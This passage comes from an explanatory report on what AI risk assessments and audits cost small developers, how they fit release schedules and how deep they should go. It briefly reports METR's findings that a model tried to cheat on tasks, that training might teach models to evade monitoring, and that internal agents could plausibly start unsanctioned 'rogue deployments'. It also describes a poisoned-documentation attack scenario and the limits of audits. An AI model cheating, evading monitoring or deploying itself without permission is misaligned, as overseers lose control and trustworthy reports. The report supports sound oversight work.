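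The two kinds of estimate have still been mixed up. The Future Society's estimate of €360,000 for documentation and quality management consists of up to €30,000 for documents and about €330,000 for a quality system. It cites the Commission's impact assessment, but the €330,000 matches the top of the range in the CEPS study, and that figure already includes up to €30,000 for the product's documentation. The Future Society therefore seems to have counted the documents twice. More importantly, 44% of its estimated cost for a general-purpose model traces back to one specialist's estimate for a medical device. The Future Society thought that a general-purpose model would need more paperwork but that looser rules would offset this, which is possible but untested.

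The number of start-ups that will face the high-risk costs is also disputed. The appliedAI Institute tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups, using a language model and human reviewers. Of the 559 they could classify, 142 (25.4%) had at least one high-risk use. The institute compares this with the Commission's forecast that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and concludes that the forecast was too low.

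The comparison mixes start-ups with applications, though. The 628 start-ups had 2,451 applications, or about four each, and the institute counted a start-up as high-risk if any of its applications was. If each of the 142 high-risk start-ups had only one high-risk application, about 5.8% of all the applications would be high-risk, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The real share could be anywhere from 5.8% to about a quarter. But a start-up needs a quality system even if only one of its applications is high-risk, so 25.4% is the better figure for the share of start-ups that will have to pay for one.

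So far, investors don't seem to be helping small developers pay for risk assessments. The institute found no difference in private funding between high-risk start-ups and the rest. It warns that the finding is only descriptive and doesn't prove that investors would refuse to pay.

### What financial audits cost small companies

The EU figures are all forecasts, but records of American financial audits show what firms actually paid under a comparable duty. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 404 requires the managers of every public company to assess the company's controls against errors and fraud in its accounts. Many companies must also pay an independent auditor to check that assessment.

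Congress later exempted smaller companies from the auditor's check, and regulators extended the exemption. It now covers companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares, and those with up to $700 million if their yearly revenue is below $100 million. Companies that have recently gone public can also be exempt for up to five years. All of these exempt companies still have to do their own assessment.

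*Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), looked at 98 companies that lost the exemption between 2019 and 2023. Auditors don't bill separately for the extra check, so GAO measured the change in each company's total audit fee. The fee rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year the exemption ended. It had risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies had asked their auditors to start early. The median increase was $47,000 the year after.

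GAO also compared fees at 96 of the companies, controlling for revenue, and found that those without the exemption paid 19% more. The sample was random but too small to represent all American public companies. The companies were also much richer than the coding-agent firm. If $219,000 was about 13% of a typical fee, they were already paying their auditors well over $1 million.

These results show what the check costs but not how the burden changes with company size, so GAO relied on earlier research for that. Two studies found that smaller companies spent more on section 404 as a percentage of their assets, and one of them attributed this to fixed costs. A 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti, with more than 500 respondents, also suggests that costs grow more slowly than revenue. Companies with $1 billion to $10 billion in revenue spent an average of $1 million to $1.3 million on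 their internal work, while those with more than $10 billion spent about $1.8 million.

The gap was wider for the smallest companies, according to figures from an earlier GAO study reported in Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms*. Public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, almost nine times the 13 cents paid by those worth more than $1 billion. Because these fees cover the whole audit, some of the difference would exist without section 404. According to RAND researchers cited in the article, the higher costs had led more small companies to leave the stock market.

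A small AI developer that paid for its own audit could spend an even larger share of its revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives $300,000 as the low end for its lightest audit, which would be 6% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue. That is about five times the share that the smallest public companies paid, and they had a mature market of auditors to choose from.

Audit bills can also grow without any change in the law. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that between 2012 and 2024 the auditor's hours spent on testing controls rose from 3,000 to 8,000, and the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the regulator's rising demands for paperwork, but officials at the regulator said their standard had not changed since 2007. A developer budgeting for an AI audit should allow for a similar increase, because assessors are still working out how much evidence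 they need.

It is less clear what small companies lose by being exempt from the auditor's check. GAO examined 100 cases in which a company had to correct its published accounts. Among the exempt companies, 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses in them, compared with 59% of the others. But all 100 cases involved errors, so the comparison can't show whether the exemption makes errors more common. For 2014 to 2016, the Securities and Exchange Commission found that 2.5% of the small exempt companies corrected a serious error each year, compared with 2.7% of mid-sized companies that had to have the check. The rate was 4% among recently listed companies with the exemption, but either their youth or the missing check could explain that.

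Auditors also miss many problems. A 2023 study that GAO reviewed found that they had given a favourable opinion of controls at 66% of the companies that later had to correct their accounts. Accounting has settled rules, and companies eventually discover many of their mistakes. An AI assessor has neither advantage when judging whether a model could help cause a disaster that has never happened. A small developer could therefore pay proportionally more than a small public company and get weaker assurance.

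A company can recover part of an audit fee if the audit makes it cheaper to raise money, a benefit that head count and revenue figures don't show. Several studies in GAO's review found that investors demanded better terms from companies that disclosed less, which made raising money more expensive for those companies. AI start-ups have less incentive to pay for a risk assessment as long as their funding doesn't depend on how carefully they handle risk.

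### Whether money explains what developers publish

Lack of money does not seem to be the main reason for thin risk assessments, because public documents suggest that even the richest developers don't have thorough ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI, the best of 12 providers, only 28% for risk analysis and evaluation. On The Future Society's figures, the extra work for a model trained with 10^26 operations would cost 0.07% of the investment. Even if the true cost were 20 times higher, it would be 1.4%, so companies of this kind could pay for much more risk assessment than they describe.

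Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, give a more favourable picture. They compared the third draft of the EU's Code with the safety frameworks, model cards (documents that describe a model and its test results) and other public papers of more than a dozen companies. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. For most of the draft's safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies.

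Those passages predate the legal duty, so some companies evidently thought such measures worth promising without one. But the minimum was only five companies out of more than a dozen, so several may have published nothing relevant on a given measure. Stelling and colleagues looked for any relevant passage and did not judge whether it would satisfy the Code, so a vague promise to involve outside experts could count, as could a detailed account of who they were and what they tested.

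The two reviews are compatible, because a company can mention nearly every topic in its framework and still explain very little about how it estimates risk. Some of the reasons are unrelated to cost. Lawyers may worry that a written estimate of harm will turn up in a lawsuit, or that a public description of a weakness will help an attacker. Managers may dislike setting a limit in advance that could later stop a profitable release. For a company with billions in revenue, these explanations are more believable than a shortage of funds.

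If a small developer such as the coding-agent firm publishes nothing about risk, the reason is harder to tell. The firm may have been unable to pay for tests, tested the agent and kept the results private, decided that its product was harmless, or never thought about the question. *The Perils of Agency* found that such developers may also lack the knowledge to do the work.

The price of the missing items gives some indication. A firm can do several useful things in a day or two:

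- name the version of the product that it tested, and the date
- list the harms that it considered and those that it didn't examine
- state who in the firm can stop a release
- publish an address where outsiders can report a weakness

A human trial or an outside audit costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, so if a small developer publishes the four cheap items but has no audit, lack of money is a likely explanation. Lack of money explains little if the developer omits the cheap items too. A rich company has no financial excuse for omitting either the cheap items or the expensive ones.

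A longer report does not necessarily reflect a better assessment. A small open-weight developer might publish its training data, its test code and every failed attempt, because openness helps it attract users and staff. Outsiders could then check its claims without paying for access. A large company might publish a polished 100-page document that doesn't let outsiders repeat any of its tests. The small developer would have disclosed more, but it might never have considered how a criminal would use its model.

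The American laws will make fair comparisons even harder because they require large frontier developers to publish more than small ones. Any difference in what the two groups publish from 2026 on could reflect these requirements. To learn whether money matters, a researcher would have to compare firms with the same legal duties and models of similar ability, before and after some of them raised new funds. If a start-up's risk work was no more thorough after a $100 million investment, lack of money was not the main obstacle.

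## Fitting the assessment to the release schedule

A developer with enough money for a thorough assessment may still not have enough time for one. Suppose investors give the coding-agent firm $2 million for risk work six weeks before a launch. The firm can hire testers and rent more computing power within days. But it can't test the launch version until its engineers finish building it, and specialists can't judge the results until those tests have been run.

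Much of the work can start early. In an illustrative 12-week assessment, the team might spend eight weeks describing the system, writing scenarios, building test tasks and finding specialists, all before the product is ready. The last four weeks need a near-final version, and the steps have to happen in order:

- Weeks 1 and 2: testers attack the agent and read the logs.
- Week 3: specialists study the results and make their first estimates.
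- Week 4: specialists read one another's reasons and revise their estimates, the team completes the log, and someone decides whether to release.

Doubling the number of testers might save a few days in the first two weeks, but it would save none in the fourth week, because specialists can't respond to estimates until they have been made. If the testers find a serious weakness, the engineers have to fix it and the testers must repeat part of their work on the new version.

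The results may not stay valid for long either. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* says a whole assessment can become invalid when its assumptions about the system's behaviour or safeguards fail. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, an audit conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, because developers adjust the model and the software around it and users change what they do with it.

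### How fast models change and how long testers get

Epoch AI has tracked which model ranks highest on its index of model capability, which combines more than 50 benchmarks. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, so clear changes were less frequent.

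The seven weeks reflect competition among all developers, not how often any one of them releases a model. Epoch's release dates also show the pace of individual companies. OpenAI released at least seven versions, not counting its smaller and cheaper models, in the 37 weeks from GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, to GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. The longest gap between these releases was 61 days, which is too short for a 12-week assessment.

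Outside assessors have had much less than 12 weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects the testing times that developers and assessors had disclosed. An AI model did most of the research for it and a person checked some of the entries, so the table cites the original document for each figure.

| Model and release date | Outside assessor | Testing time | Original document |
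|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | OpenAI's system card |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | METR's report |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | Anthropic's system card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | Anthropic's system card |
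| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | OpenAI's system card |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. None of the periods in the table is that long. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it received four weeks before release and tested for three weeks. Many developers have not disclosed how long their testers had, so these cases may not be typical. The legal duties behind the Code began only in August 2025, after some of these releases.

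A short testing period can prevent an assessor from reaching a conclusion. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time.

A company's own staff may face the same pressure. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut its testing time. According to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025), eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally take several months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless.

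OpenAI disputed that this made its testing worse. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that the company credited automated tests with saving time, and that Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, thought it had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Not every tester was limited to a few days, since METR had three weeks with o3. Automation is a good explanation for faster reruns of existing tests. It explains less about the work that the Financial Times found missing, which was fine-tuning the newer models to see how dangerous they could become, because that work needs custom data and outside experts.

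More time would help assessors, but some questions would remain open. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it had access to the final version, a version without guardrails, and the model's raw reasoning. It tried to estimate the length, in human working time, of the software tasks that the model could complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's many attempts at cheating as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. It also argued that testers can't use a traditional pre-release evaluation to find out whether training is teaching models to evade a company's monitoring, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. Assessors can study those systems at any time of year, which is one reason to separate part of the assessment from the launch.

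### A year with seven releases

Suppose a developer plans seven releases in a year, about one every seven and a half weeks, and a thorough assessment takes its team 12 weeks. The developer could repeat the whole assessment for each release, or do one full assessment as a baseline and spend a week before each release checking whether the changes affect its conclusions. The figures below are illustrative, and a team-week is one week of work by the whole team.

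| Plan | Calculation | Team-weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Full assessment for each release | 7 × 12 | 84 |
| One baseline and a one-week check for each release | 12 + 7 × 1 | 19 |
| The same, with one full reassessment after a major change | 12 + 7 × 1 + 12 | 31 |

A single team can't do 84 weeks of work in a year. A rich developer could hire a second team, but each version would still have to wait four weeks, more than half the time between releases, for the work that needs a near-final product. A firm of 20 people couldn't carry out this plan, but it might manage 19 or even 31 team-weeks if it can spare a team.

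A check of limited changes could plausibly take one week. By the earlier estimate, redoing six of the 30 scenarios takes 96 hours, or three days for four people. That leaves two days to rerun tests and make a decision. If the check took two weeks, the yearly total without a reassessment would rise from 19 weeks to 26.

The savings depend mostly on how often a change is big enough to require a full reassessment. With five such changes in a year, the total would be 79 team-weeks. With six, it would be 91, which is more than assessing every release in full. A developer whose product changes that much has little use for a baseline. But many changes affect only part of an assessment. If a new tool affects ten of the 30 scenarios, the team might need four extra weeks rather than 12.

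A baseline lasts longer if it allows for more capable models. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max looked mainly at the risks from further development, using the trend in capabilities to estimate how far later models might get. METR had done much the same after testing GPT-5. The coding-agent firm could judge its safeguards against an agent that finds twice as many software flaws as the current one. The conclusion would then hold through a few ordinary updates, but not if a new model improved much faster than the trend.

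### What should reopen a finding

The developer has to record what each finding depends on to know whether a release affects the baseline. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends stating each finding's assumptions and conditions, and having the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds. It also recommends combining periodic deep reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with automatic monitoring of things that change quickly and reviews after major events.

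For the poisoned documentation scenario, the firm's entry could be short:

- Finding: risk level 2 for one year.
- Version tested: agent 2.3, with the supplier's model dated March 5.
- Safeguard: the filter lets through at most 5% of attacks.
- Access: the agent can read customers' keys but can't send data outside the customer's network.
- Customers: fewer than 500, with no payment companies among them.

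An engineer can compare this entry with a planned release in a few minutes. An entry like "The agent is safe for normal use" would be useless because no particular change would contradict it.

Four kinds of change should reopen a finding, whatever the version number:

| Change | Example for the coding agent | Part of the assessment to redo |
|---|---|---|
| A jump in capability | A new model completes attacks that the old one never could | Scenarios that relied on the agent's inability |
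| New tools or access | The agent can now install software on live servers | Scenarios involving that access, and its interactions with other properties |
| A change in safeguards | The firm replaces the filter, or turns it off for one customer | Estimates of successful misuse, and tests of the filter |
| An incident | A thief uses a similar product to steal keys | The likelihood of that route, and of others like it |

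The firm should also set limits on growth, because the risk level in the earlier ransomware example went up when the number of customers rose from 200 to 2,000.

Capability triggers need to be defined numerically. Suppose the agent has failed all 60 attempts to move from one customer's machine to another, so its true success rate is probably below 5%. The firm reruns the 60 attempts before each release, which costs about $110 at the average price given earlier, and treats a single success as a warning. If the true rate had risen to 5%, the rerun would produce a warning 95% of the time. But if the rate had stayed at 1%, which is consistent with the baseline result, it would still produce a false alarm 45% of the time.

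A firm that began a 12-week reassessment after each of these alarms would soon stop running the test. It could instead make 240 more attempts after the first success, at a cost of about $440. It would expect two or three successes if the true rate were 1% and about 12 if it were 5%, so it could usually tell the two rates apart in a day.

Each finding also needs an owner, who decides whether a change requires reopening it. In a small firm this could be a senior engineer who spends a day or two on each release. The owner should see planned changes before the engineers build them, and should not be someone whose bonus depends on the launch date. A deputy has to be able to take over, or the check will lapse when the owner is away.

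The owner must be able to delay the release, because otherwise the check can only record a problem. Delaying is easier if the firm has not promised customers an exact date. Having something smaller to release also helps. If the new server access needs three more weeks of work, the firm can ship the other improvements and leave that feature switched off.

A firm that builds on another company's model has to track that company's release schedule as well as its own. The supplier may release a new model every six weeks, and switching to it can change the abilities of the firm's agent even if the firm hasn't changed its own code. Many of the models in Epoch AI's data have a date in their identifiers, so the firm can record which one it tested. If the supplier lets customers stay on a dated version, the firm can test the new model before switching. Otherwise, the firm's findings may be out of date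 as soon as the supplier changes the model.

### Reports every few months

Some large developers have begun to separate part of their risk assessment from individual releases. Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has included Risk Reports on catastrophic risks, which the company expects to publish every three to six months. It still publishes a system card with each new model, mainly about the model's capabilities. The Risk Reports are supposed to combine the system cards' results with a description of the company's safeguards and the reasons for its decisions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, covers the reports' timing, contents, redactions and outside review.

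METR has tried a similar approach from outside, studying AI companies rather than any particular release. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected this to change substantially within months. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise for August to October 2026.

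A periodic assessment can find problems that have nothing to do with a new model. Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on August 14, disclosed that the company's bioweapon filters were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A team that only compared each new model with the last one could miss such a gap through several releases. The company also gave itself a worse safety verdict than it had in February, which would be harder to do in a document that accompanies a product launch.

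But a developer can release several models between reports. At the pace of OpenAI's seven releases, a developer would release about two to four models in three to six months. Epoch AI's data list Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 as released between Anthropic's first and second reports. The second report covered the period up to July 15, so it was a month out of date when it came out. Assessing each release provides evidence when somebody has to make a decision about it. A developer that published only periodic reports could release a dangerous model months before explaining the risk.

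A slower schedule should leave more time for outside review, but Anthropic's policy doesn't guarantee that review will happen. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy requires an independent review only if a model is "highly capable", a very high bar, and the company considers its report significantly redacted. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* notes that the company has otherwise promised only to "work towards" comprehensive public reviews. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request a review and to approve the choice of reviewers. The METR exercise also had limits, since any of the four companies could have left without the public knowing, and METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions.

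The useful part of this model for a small developer is the in-depth assessment once or twice a year, which it can do in a quiet month without following Anthropic's publishing schedule. It also needs the short check before each release, because nobody outside the company is likely to examine its product between in-depth assessments.

### When the schedule goes wrong

Some assessments cover an earlier version of a model than the one customers get. A week before OpenAI released GPT-4.5, METR received a checkpoint of the model, a version saved before development finished. A former technical employee of OpenAI told the Financial Times that testing checkpoints was bad practice, while the company said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

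Early checkpoints give assessors more time, and OpenAI also gives some assessors versions with fewer safeguards. But the results may not hold for the finished product. A developer can check by running a sample of the same tasks on the final version and investigating any large difference. Readers can also look for a list of what changed after the tested version.

A "minor" update can be more dangerous than a new model. *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*, by thezvi, described OpenAI's o3 as only modestly more intelligent but still a big upgrade, because it was much better at using tools. Version 2.3.1 of the coding agent might only add permission to install software on a customer's live servers. Its benchmark scores would not change, but an attacker who got past the filter could do much more damage. The warning sign is a release note that mentions a new integration or permission when the risk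 log has no new entry. A firm can prevent this by requiring the owner of the affected findings to review every change to the agent's permissions, however small the engineers consider it.

Developers can also finish assessments too late to affect the release. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and the changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) shows that the model's Sabotage Risk Report followed on February 10. The work may have been finished by launch, since a company may need a few days to edit a document for the public, but outsiders could not examine the report's argument until people were already using the model.

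The outside review of Anthropic's first Risk Report took much longer. On May 8, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research, 13 weeks after the release of Opus 4.6 and three weeks after that of its successor, Opus 4.7. Anthropic had argued in that section that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its own tests had become too easy to be informative. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

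METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating an important field of research. Those are sensible reasons to believe in May that Opus 4.6 was safe in this respect, but they could not have justified releasing it in February, when part of this evidence did not exist. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the original report alone.

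A customer or investor can check whether an assessment informed a release by asking when the last test ended, when the owner approved the findings, and when the first customer got access. If the owner approved the findings after the first customer got access, the assessment did not inform the release. If all three happened on the same day, the owner probably had little time to read the results and no real chance to delay the release.

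## Choosing how deep to go

A firm that sets aside a quiet month for an in-depth assessment still has to decide how finely to analyse the risks and how far an outsider should check its claims. These are separate choices, though they are easy to confuse because both have numbered levels that cost more towards the top. A team could spend most of a year on scenarios that nobody outside the firm reads, and an auditor could confirm that a firm had done a very shallow assessment as described.

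### Eleven settings for the analysis

Assessors who use the PRA for AI workbook pick one of eleven Assessment Maturity Levels (AMLs) before they start. Each level describes the depth of one assessment rather than the maturity of an organisation, so the name is a little misleading.

Each level has a three-digit code. The first digit shows how finely the team divides the system. At 0 the team rates only the ten groups, at 1 it rates the groups but uses the 61 aspects as prompts, and at 2 it rates every aspect separately. A 2 as the second digit adds the search for pairs that interact, and a 1 as the third adds the comparison with 26 ways harm can spread. AML-008 doesn't fit this pattern. It covers only a "focused range", presumably a few groups the team selects.

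The table uses the assumptions of the earlier estimate (four assessors, three scenarios per item, and four hours per person on each scenario) for every level. The hours are illustrative, and those for AML-008 are based on the team selecting three groups.

| Level | What the team rates | Interacting pairs | Ways harm spreads | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AML-008 | A focused range | No | No | 144 |
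| AML-010 | Ten groups | No | No | 480 |
| AML-020 | Ten groups | Yes | No | 557 |
| AML-110 | Ten groups, aspects as prompts | No | No | 480 |
| AML-111 | Ten groups, aspects as prompts | No | Yes | 584 |
| AML-120 | Ten groups, aspects as prompts | Yes | No | 557 |
| AML-121 | Ten groups, aspects as prompts | Yes | Yes | 668 |
| AML-210 | 61 aspects | No | No | 2,928 |
| AML-211 | 61 aspects | No | Yes | 3,562 |
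| AML-220 | 61 aspects | Yes | No | 6,230 |
| AML-221 | 61 aspects | Yes | Yes | 7,183 |

The hours leave out the time to read the prompts, and the time to write any new scenarios that the 26 ways suggest.

A higher code doesn't always mean a more thorough search. AML-210 takes more than four times as long as AML-121, but the team doesn't look for interactions or for the ways harm can spread, as it does in AML-121. The coding agent's main danger comes from an interaction, so AML-210 could be the worse choice for it despite the extra 2,260 hours.

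Wisakanto and colleagues call AML-120 the most efficient level for a standard assessment, and these estimates support that view. Adding the search for pairs takes 77 hours in a group assessment, compared with 3,302 hours in an assessment of all the aspects.

A firm can also combine levels. Suppose the coding-agent firm finishes AML-120 and finds its highest risks in two groups, "agency" and "operational affordance", with six aspects each. It could then rate only those 12 aspects separately. That would take 576 hours for 36 scenarios, 66 hours for the pairs and 48 hours for three more scenarios. These 690 hours would bring the total, including the first pass, to 1,247, a fifth of what AML-220 takes. The firm would miss interactions between those 12 aspects and the other 49, except any found in the group-level check.

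According to the guidance, assessors should choose a level by weighing the system's complexity and possible impact against their expertise, time and access to data, as well as any legal requirements. PRA for AI adds stakeholders' priorities. The guidance doesn't specify how much each factor should count, so two firms with identical models could choose AML-010 and AML-220 and both claim to have followed it. The report card shows which level a firm used, but not whether it chose a low one because the system was harmless or because it ran out of money. The firm could explain this by adding a sentence such as "With two more assessors, we would have rated the aspects separately."

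### How far an outsider can vouch for the result

*Frontier AI Auditing*, whose cost estimates appeared earlier, defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can give. The levels apply to companies whose systems are no more than a year behind the best available.

| Level | Typical work | What auditors can detect | What they can't detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
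| AAL-2 | Several months, with deeper access, internal records and staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas they didn't sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered monitoring systems or hardware |
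| AAL-4 | Continuous, with surprise inspections and verified hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, an auditor would attack the coding agent, read the firm's risk log and interview a few key people. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the firm's tests, check that customers are using the version the firm tested, and ask engineers how they really decide on a release. The paper described AAL-3 and AAL-4 as not yet feasible in January 2026. Its guess was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

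*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends choosing a level by comparing the cost of the audit with the damage a mistaken conclusion would do. A lower level is enough when that damage would be small, while a higher one makes sense when the risks are graver or the company has strong incentives to cut corners. The paper proposes AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, which might be those that have, in the past year, released a system within three months of the state of the art. It deliberately leaves the exact thresholds open.

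Outsiders can learn more from a light audit of a small firm than of a large one. The main weakness of an AAL-1 audit is that it covers one system and reveals little about the rest of the company, which may be running a riskier model internally. The paper makes an exception for a company that does almost nothing besides developing the audited system. A firm of 20 people with a single product is close to that exception, so an outsider would learn more about it than about Google from the same three weeks of work. The auditor would still depend on the staff's honesty.

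Analysis and assurance can't replace each other. If the coding-agent firm wrote only 11 scenarios and then paid for an AAL-2 audit, it would mostly be paying a specialist to find that its analysis was too shallow. It should finish a broad assessment of its own first. But a sceptical customer has little reason to trust even a 6,000-hour assessment if nobody has checked it, because the people who wrote it want to sell the product.

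### Screening before the expensive work

Screening could spare many small developers most of this expense. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes a screen for general-purpose models in the EU. The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published the study, but the opinion in it is an outside expert's, not the Commission's.

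The proposal has two triggers for treating a model as a systemic risk. One is high general capability. The other is a tendency towards specific harms, which safety benchmarks are supposed to reveal. Because those benchmarks can be expensive, developers would run them in two stages:

- Every model takes fairly cheap tests of general capability, along with quick checks for harmful manipulation and loss of control.
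- A model goes on to the costly safety tests if it exceeds a capability threshold, raises a red flag in the quick checks, or is meant for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis or critical infrastructure.

All other models would generally skip the costly tests. A group of experts from several disciplines would set the threshold, and Vanschoren suggests reviewing the benchmarks about every six months.

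The proposal's quick checks cover only two of the four risks in the EU's Code of Practice, leaving out cyber offence and weapons. Yet Vanschoren warns that a model can score below the frontier on general benchmarks and still help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. A mediocre model fine-tuned on malware could score low on general capability, raise no red flags and never be tested for hacking. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity benchmarks as fairly mature, so adding a few of their tasks to the first stage should be easy. A quick screen for biological risks would be harder to design, because someone has to decide which questions are really dangerous.

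Australia's federal government already screens its own AI projects, though not the models themselves. According to Australian Government Architecture's *AI impact assessment tool*, certain federal bodies must assess the AI uses that the government's policy covers. Private developers aren't bound by this rule, but they could use the same method, which is run by the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA).

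An officer rates the likelihood and consequence of each kind of risk. Under DTA's *Threshold assessment outcome*, an officer who finds every risk low may recommend skipping the full assessment, but a second officer must review the analysis and agree. If any risk is medium or higher, the agency must complete the full assessment, change the project until every risk is low, or abandon it.

The instructions push ratings upwards. Officers following DTA's *Inherent risk assessment* rate each risk before they count any new safeguards. If they are unsure or disagree, they choose the higher rating, and the highest single rating applies to the whole project. In the pilot version, DTA's *Threshold assessment* let officers count safeguards that were only planned, so a team could get a low rating before putting them in place. DTA's *About the AI impact assessment tool* reports that 21 agencies tried an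 earlier draft between September and November 2024, and DTA released the current *Guidance for the AI impact assessment tool* in December 2025.

The pilot's risk matrix was also strict. Only six of its 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence counted as low risk, and none of the six had a major or severe consequence, so an officer couldn't dismiss a disaster by calling it rare. Even minor harms were rated medium if they were merely "possible", which would give a huge number of ordinary products a medium rating.

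Agencies can accept such a strict screen because the next step is fairly cheap, since the full assessment continues the same form with further topics, such as fairness. If the next step were a €400,000 study, the same screen would waste a lot of money. A developer that adopts the Australian rule should therefore put one or two intermediate steps between the screen and the deepest assessment.

Two Australian states screen projects in other ways. New South Wales uses a spreadsheet that sorts projects by risk, and iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* quotes the state's claim that it cuts assessment time from days to under 30 minutes. That figure doesn't measure how many serious risks a half-hour check misses. Queensland reserves its short form for limited uses that avoid a list of high risks, which Queensland Government's *FAIRA LITE framework* says includes human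 safety, security infrastructure, financial systems and settings prone to crime. A team hoping to use the short form would find it harder to dispute such a list than a rating, because whether an agent has access to a bank's systems is a question of fact.

### When more depth is worth the price

Once a product has failed the screen, the firm needs a way to decide how much more to spend. A deeper assessment is useful if it could change what the firm does, for example by leading it to delay a release, remove a feature or add a safeguard. The firm should go deeper when:

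chance that the result changes the decision × harm avoided if it does > cost of the assessment + cost of the delay

Suppose an assessment costs €400,000 and has a 2% chance of changing the decision. Without counting the cost of delay, it breaks even if the changed decision avoids €20 million of harm (€400,000 ÷ 0.02). If the assessment also delays the launch and that costs the firm another €200,000, the break-even figure rises to €30 million.

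| Chance that the result changes the decision | Break-even harm without delay | Break-even harm with €200,000 of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €80 million | €120 million |
| 2% | €20 million | €30 million |
| 10% | €4 million | €6 million |

The harm in this rule is the average across possible outcomes, not the worst case. In the earlier ransomware scenario, the agent had a 1 in 500 chance of contributing to $200 million in damage within a year, or an average loss of $400,000. If a further study had a 10% chance of persuading the firm to block this use completely, it would be worth at most $40,000 for this scenario. A firm that entered the full $200 million in the formula would value the study at $20 million, overvaluing it by a factor of 500.

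An assessment covers many scenarios, so the firm has to add up their values. The total should also include scenarios nobody has thought of yet, which are often both the best reason for a deeper assessment and the hardest to quantify.

The chance of changing the decision depends partly on the managers. If they intend to launch whatever the assessors find, the chance is zero, and the firm would do better to spend the money on safeguards. It also depends on how close a risk is to the firm's limit. In the ransomware scenario, for example, even proof of the agent's hacking ability would have left the risk level unchanged. Before paying for more work, the firm should write down which result would make it act differently, and postpone the work if nobody can name one.

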